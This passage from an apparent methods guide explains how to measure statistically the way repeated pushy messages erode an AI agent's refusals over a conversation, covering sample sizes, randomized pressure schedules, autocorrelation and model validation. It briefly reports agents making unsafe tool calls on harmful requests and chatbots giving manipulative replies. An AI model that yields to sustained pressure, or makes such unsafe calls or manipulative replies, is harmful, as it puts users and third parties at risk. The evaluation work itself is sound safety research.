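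For each probe, the experimenter records the reply, any tool calls and the step at which a refusal occurs. The rate of tool calls is also needed to interpret the rate of unsafe calls. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Command-R's overall rate of unsafe calls looked low because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. Hadeliya and colleagues note that a single refusal rate doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses at once from one that stops halfway through the task. Jordan used two judge models from other providers and logged requests blocked by a provider's filter separately, because nothing said in the conversation can change such a block.

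The experimenter has to fix the stopping turn in advance. If they stop each run when the agent first gives in, the record will contain no recoveries.

### The floor and the pilot

The experimenter first runs pairs of undisturbed conversations on the same tasks to measure the stochastic floor. If each request has a 50% chance of being refused and two identical agents answer ten requests each, the difference between their refusal rates will have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. A larger spread means that the conversations themselves have diverged.

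In a small pilot, the experimenter then tests scaling and time invariance by sending single pushy messages of two strengths, early and late in the run. The experimenter can word the milder message so that its immediate effect is half that of the stronger one, then check whether its effect is still half as large some turns later.

The pilot can detect only large departures from an LTI model. With 200 pairs of conversations at each of two turns, and the noise assumptions used in the next table, it would usually detect that a 10-point effect early in the run had vanished later. It would detect a drop from 10 points to 5 only about a third of the time.

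### What single pulses cost

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models. It works equally well for pairs of conversations:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and K is the number of answers from each conversation. σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances from sampling the answers, and ω² is the variance of the true difference across pairs. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so the first factor is 7.85.

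Suppose a pushy message lowers the refusal rate by 10 points, the rate is near 50%, and each conversation provides one answer. If the two groups are separate, the total variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and n is about 390 conversations per group. If the effect then shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per turn, only 3.3 points are left five turns later. Since n grows with 1/δ², following the effect that far takes about 3,650 conversations per group.

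Pairing conversations and sampling repeated answers reduce the number of conversations needed. The table is based on a true chance of refusal that is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in one of Miller's examples, and has a correlation of 0.5 between paired conversations.

| Design | To detect 10 points | To detect 3.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations, one answer each | 392 per group | 3,655 per group |
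| Paired conversations, one answer each | 327 pairs | 3,046 pairs |
| Paired conversations, ten answers each | 92 pairs | 853 pairs |

More answers per conversation eventually stop helping, because they don't reduce ω². Jordan found the same with requests, where most of the variation came from real differences between the 60 items. The 95% interval for the effect on Opus 5 was about ±8.4 points, but it would have been about ±5.3 points if all 600 conversations in each condition had been independent.

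Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove sampling noise. In the evenly spread example, this would turn every chance above 50% into certainty and every chance below 50% into zero, which triples the variance between questions. It would also change the agent under study. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free library for simple sample-size calculations of this kind, but it doesn't model how an effect fades over turns.

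### Varying the input at every turn

A pulse experiment uses each conversation for only one message. It is cheaper to flip a coin at every turn and add a pushy or a neutral sentence accordingly. The experimenter then fits

R(t) = m + h₁·u(t−1) + h₂·u(t−2) + … + h₂₀·u(t−20) + noise,

where R(t) is the refusal rate, u is 1 for a pushy sentence and 0 for a neutral one, and h₁ is the effect on the first probe after the message. The list of h values is the estimated impulse response.

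As in the first example, the input has to be persistently exciting, here enough to separate the effects of 20 lags. One can check this by writing the input as a row and adding copies below it, each shifted one turn further than the row above. Sivaranjani and colleagues define an input as persistently exciting of order k if none of k such rows is a weighted sum of the others. Constant pressure has order 1. Pressure on every second turn has order 2, because the third row is identical to the first, so the effect of the latest message can't be separated from the effect of the one two turns before it. Estimating 20 lags requires an order of at least 20, which an input chosen by coin flips soon reaches.

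The agent experiment needs thousands of turns because of noise. Without noise, a suitable record of 23 turns would be enough to determine every possible ten-turn response of a linear system with two internal states, according to the formula in Sivaranjani and colleagues.

Instead of coin flips, engineers often use a pseudo-random binary sequence, a fixed series of ones and zeros that looks random. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes how to generate one with a row of N memory cells. The sequence lasts 2^N − 1 steps, and its longest run of identical values lasts N steps. That run should be longer than the system takes to respond, or the data will contain little information about the level where it settles. An agent with a = 0.8 takes about 11 turns to complete 90% of its response, so it would need 11 cells and 2,047 turns. If each value is held for three turns, four cells are enough,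 giving a longest run of 12 turns and a total of 45 turns.

Because the experimenter can run many short conversations with an agent instead of one long one, it is simpler to choose the pushy messages with separate coin flips in each conversation. Coin flips rarely produce 11 pushy messages in a row, so sustained pressure needs its own test.

#### How much this saves

With a refusal rate near 50% and one answer per probe, detecting the 3.3-point effect takes about 7,310 probed turns, which also provide estimates for all the other lags. At 40 turns per conversation, that is 183 conversations, compared with 7,310 across the two groups of the unpaired pulse experiment.

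The saving depends on additivity, which the regression assumes. Medical researchers face the same issue in micro-randomized trials, where software decides at random, perhaps thousands of times per participant, whether to provide a treatment such as a phone message (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015, *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth*). Lin and Qian (2026) point out in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* that the measured effect depends on how often the trial sends messages. Likewise, a pushy message may have a different effect in a conversation where half of the messages are pushy than in an otherwise calm one.

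Their method doesn't need to assume additivity to estimate the effect of one message followed by no others, because it uses only the stretches in which no other message followed. If coin flips decide when messages are sent, only about one stretch in 32 can be used to measure an effect five turns later. The experiment would then need about 234,000 probed turns, or 5,850 conversations, which would eliminate most of the saving.

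### Turns in one conversation are not independent

The calculation also assumes that noise is nearly independent from one turn to the next. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, tested this assumption on 11,639 message-reply pairs from 202 conversations between people and chatbots. Schessl computed 66 metrics at each turn, such as how far the meaning had moved since the last turn, and measured each metric's lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between its values at consecutive turns. Its average ranged from −0.39 to 0.92 across the metrics. Running totals had the highest values, as one would expect.

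Schessl then tested whether these metrics were associated with three labels, including whether a reply was manipulative. When turns were treated as independent, 65 associations passed a standard screen for significance. After a correction for dependence between turns, 30 of the 65 (46.2%) were no longer significant.

One part of the correction replaces the number of turns n with an effective number,

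n_eff = n · (1 − ρ₁·ρ₂) / (1 + ρ₁·ρ₂),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the autocorrelations of the metric and the label. In Schessl's worked example, n is 200 and the autocorrelations are 0.8 and 0.33. Their product is 0.264, so the effective number is about 116.5. A correlation of 0.15 then goes from p = 0.034, which usually counts as significant, to p = 0.11, which doesn't.

All 65 associations would have passed under this formula alone. The failures came from the second part of the correction, a bootstrap that repeatedly draws whole conversations at random, with replacement, and recalculates the association each time. This accounts for differences between conversations as well as between turns. For example, one running total had a correlation of 0.186 with the manipulation label over 11,395 turns, but only 0.024 after Schessl removed each conversation's average from both the total and the label.

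The 46.2% is specific to this dataset. The conversations came from four users, one of whom supplied 79.1% of the turn pairs. Handling missing values at the start of conversations differently lowered the share to 36.1%. In three public collections of human dialogue, where the labels had little or no tendency to persist, the shares were 0%, 0% and 5.3%. An association that fails the corrected test may still be real, because the correction also makes the test miss more real associations.

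Coin flips remove much of this problem because their autocorrelation is zero. The formula then gives n_eff = n, and persistent noise hardly affects the precision of the estimate at any single lag. The noise still makes the errors at neighboring lags similar, so a stretch of the estimated curve can be too high or too low by chance, which might look like a slow decay. Holding each coin flip for three turns would make the input persistent too. If the noise has an autocorrelation of 0.5, the effective number of turns would then fall by roughly half.

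Some conversations may respond more strongly than others, and randomization doesn't fix this. The experimenter should therefore calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole conversations, never single turns. Four conversations share each scenario in this design, so the experimenter should draw scenarios with replacement, keeping all four conversations together, then refit the model and repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives the intervals for the h values and the poles.

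### Fitting a model and choosing its order

The experimenter sets aside 12 of the 60 scenarios before looking at any results. The other 48 provide 192 conversations and 7,680 probed turns.

With so much sampling noise, regressing each refusal rate on the previous one and the latest input, as in the first example, badly underestimates a. If the true a is 0.8 and coin flips are the only cause of real change in the refusal rate, the regression gives about 0.18 with ten answers per probe, because most of the variation in the previous reading is noise that doesn't carry over to the next.

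The experimenter knows the inputs exactly, so they don't have this problem. In a first-order model, h₂ = a·h₁, so h₂/h₁ estimates a without being biased toward zero by measurement noise. This is a simple case of what *Adaptive Control* calls an instrumental variable method. Fitting a curve b·a^(k−1) to all 20 lags at once uses more of the data and is less sensitive to an error in h₁.

The coefficients at the early lags can also reveal a delay. *Adaptive Control* recommends treating the first coefficient as zero if it is less than 15% of the second. For an agent, the experimenter should first check that the difference between the two coefficients is larger than the uncertainty in their estimates.

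The experimenter next chooses the model's order, here the number of poles. More poles always fit the existing data at least as well, so the experimenter adds one only if it clearly improves the predictions. *Adaptive Control* suggests plotting the error against the number of parameters and finding where the curve flattens, or adding a penalty for each extra parameter. The usual penalty depends on the number of data points, which is misleading when turns within a conversation are related. It is safer to fit models with one, two and three poles to part of the 48 scenarios, test their predictions on the rest, and repeat until each part has been held out. If longer records keep requiring more poles, the decay may be closer to a power law.

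### Checking what the model leaves over

The residuals are the differences between the recorded refusal rates and the fitted ones. If the model has captured the response, they shouldn't depend on past inputs. *An efficient Bayesian experimental calibration of dynamic thermal models* (2019) checks this by plotting the correlation between the residuals and the inputs at each lag. For an agent, it also helps to check whether the residuals correlate with the product of the last two inputs. Such a correlation would mean that two pushy messages in a row have more or less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

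A second check is whether the residuals are correlated with their own past. *Adaptive Control* treats a correlation above 2.17/√N as a warning, where N is the number of readings. With 7,680 turns, the limit is 0.025, so even trivial correlations would exceed it. Subtracting the average of each 40-turn conversation also creates a false correlation of about −1/40, or −0.025, which is about as large as the limit. The experimenter should find the right limit by running the same analysis on simulated conversations of the same length.

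If the residuals depend on past inputs, the model of the response is wrong or incomplete. If they depend only on their own past, they may reflect a difficult stretch of tasks. The experimenter then needs a better noise model, but the estimated response to pressure can still be right.

### Predicting unseen conversations

In the 12 scenarios set aside, two of the four conversations receive new coin flips. The other two receive pressure for ten turns, then none for the remaining 30. The experimenter gives the fitted model only the sequence of inputs and compares its forecasts with the recorded refusal rates. Sivaranjani and colleagues distinguish this test from one-step prediction, in which the model also receives the latest measurement. A model can predict one step ahead accurately and still fail to predict drift over ten turns.

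The forecasts have to beat two simple baselines. One always predicts the average refusal rate in the fitting data. The other, "same as last turn", repeats the previous reading, so it has the advantage of using recent measurements. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) errors in percentage points under coin-flip input, again with a = 0.8 and an immediate effect of 10 points.

| Forecast | Ten answers per probe | 100 answers per probe |
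|---|---|---|
| Constant average | 17.7 | 9.7 |
| Same as last turn | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| The true model | 15.6 | 4.9 |

With ten answers per probe, even the true model is only about two points better than predicting the constant average, because most of the error is sampling noise. A small improvement therefore doesn't mean the model is bad. To reduce the noise, the experimenter could use 100 answers per probe in these conversations, or average over conversations that received the same inputs.

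The ten turns of pressure are a harder test of the linear model because they push the refusal rate further than coin flips usually do, outside the range the model was fitted on. If the refusal rate averages 50% under coin flips, the model predicts 75% without pressure, about 30% after ten pushy messages in a row, and a return to near 70% ten turns after they stop. With 24 such conversations and ten answers per probe, the sampling error at each turn is about 3 points.

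### Which results would reject the linear model

Before starting, the experimenter should decide how large each departure must be to count. With this much data, a difference of half a point could be statistically significant but too small to matter.

| Result | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| A message with half the immediate effect has more or less than half the effect later | Scaling |
| Two pushy messages in a row have more or less effect than their sum | Additivity |
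| The h values from turns 21–40 differ from those from turns 41–60 | Time invariance |
| Residuals still depend on past inputs after adding lags and poles | A linear response of the fitted order |
| Forecasts match under coin flips but not under ten turns of pressure | Linearity over the wider range |
| After pressure stops, some runs recover fully and others stay displaced | A single stable level |

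The last result is visible only in individual runs, not in their average.

Failing to beat the baselines doesn't always mean the linear model is wrong. If all the h values are close to zero and their intervals are narrow, the agent barely responds to this kind of pressure, and a constant average is the right linear model. If the intervals are wide, the experiment was too small to tell whether the agent responds. The linear model is wrong only if the agent clearly responds to pressure and the model can't predict how.

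If validation fails, *Adaptive Control* recommends repeating all the steps with appropriate changes. The experimenter might add a pole to the model, use weaker pressure, or fit early and late turns separately. But once results from the 12 reserved scenarios have influenced such a choice, those scenarios no longer count as unseen, and the experimenter needs to test the revised model on new ones.
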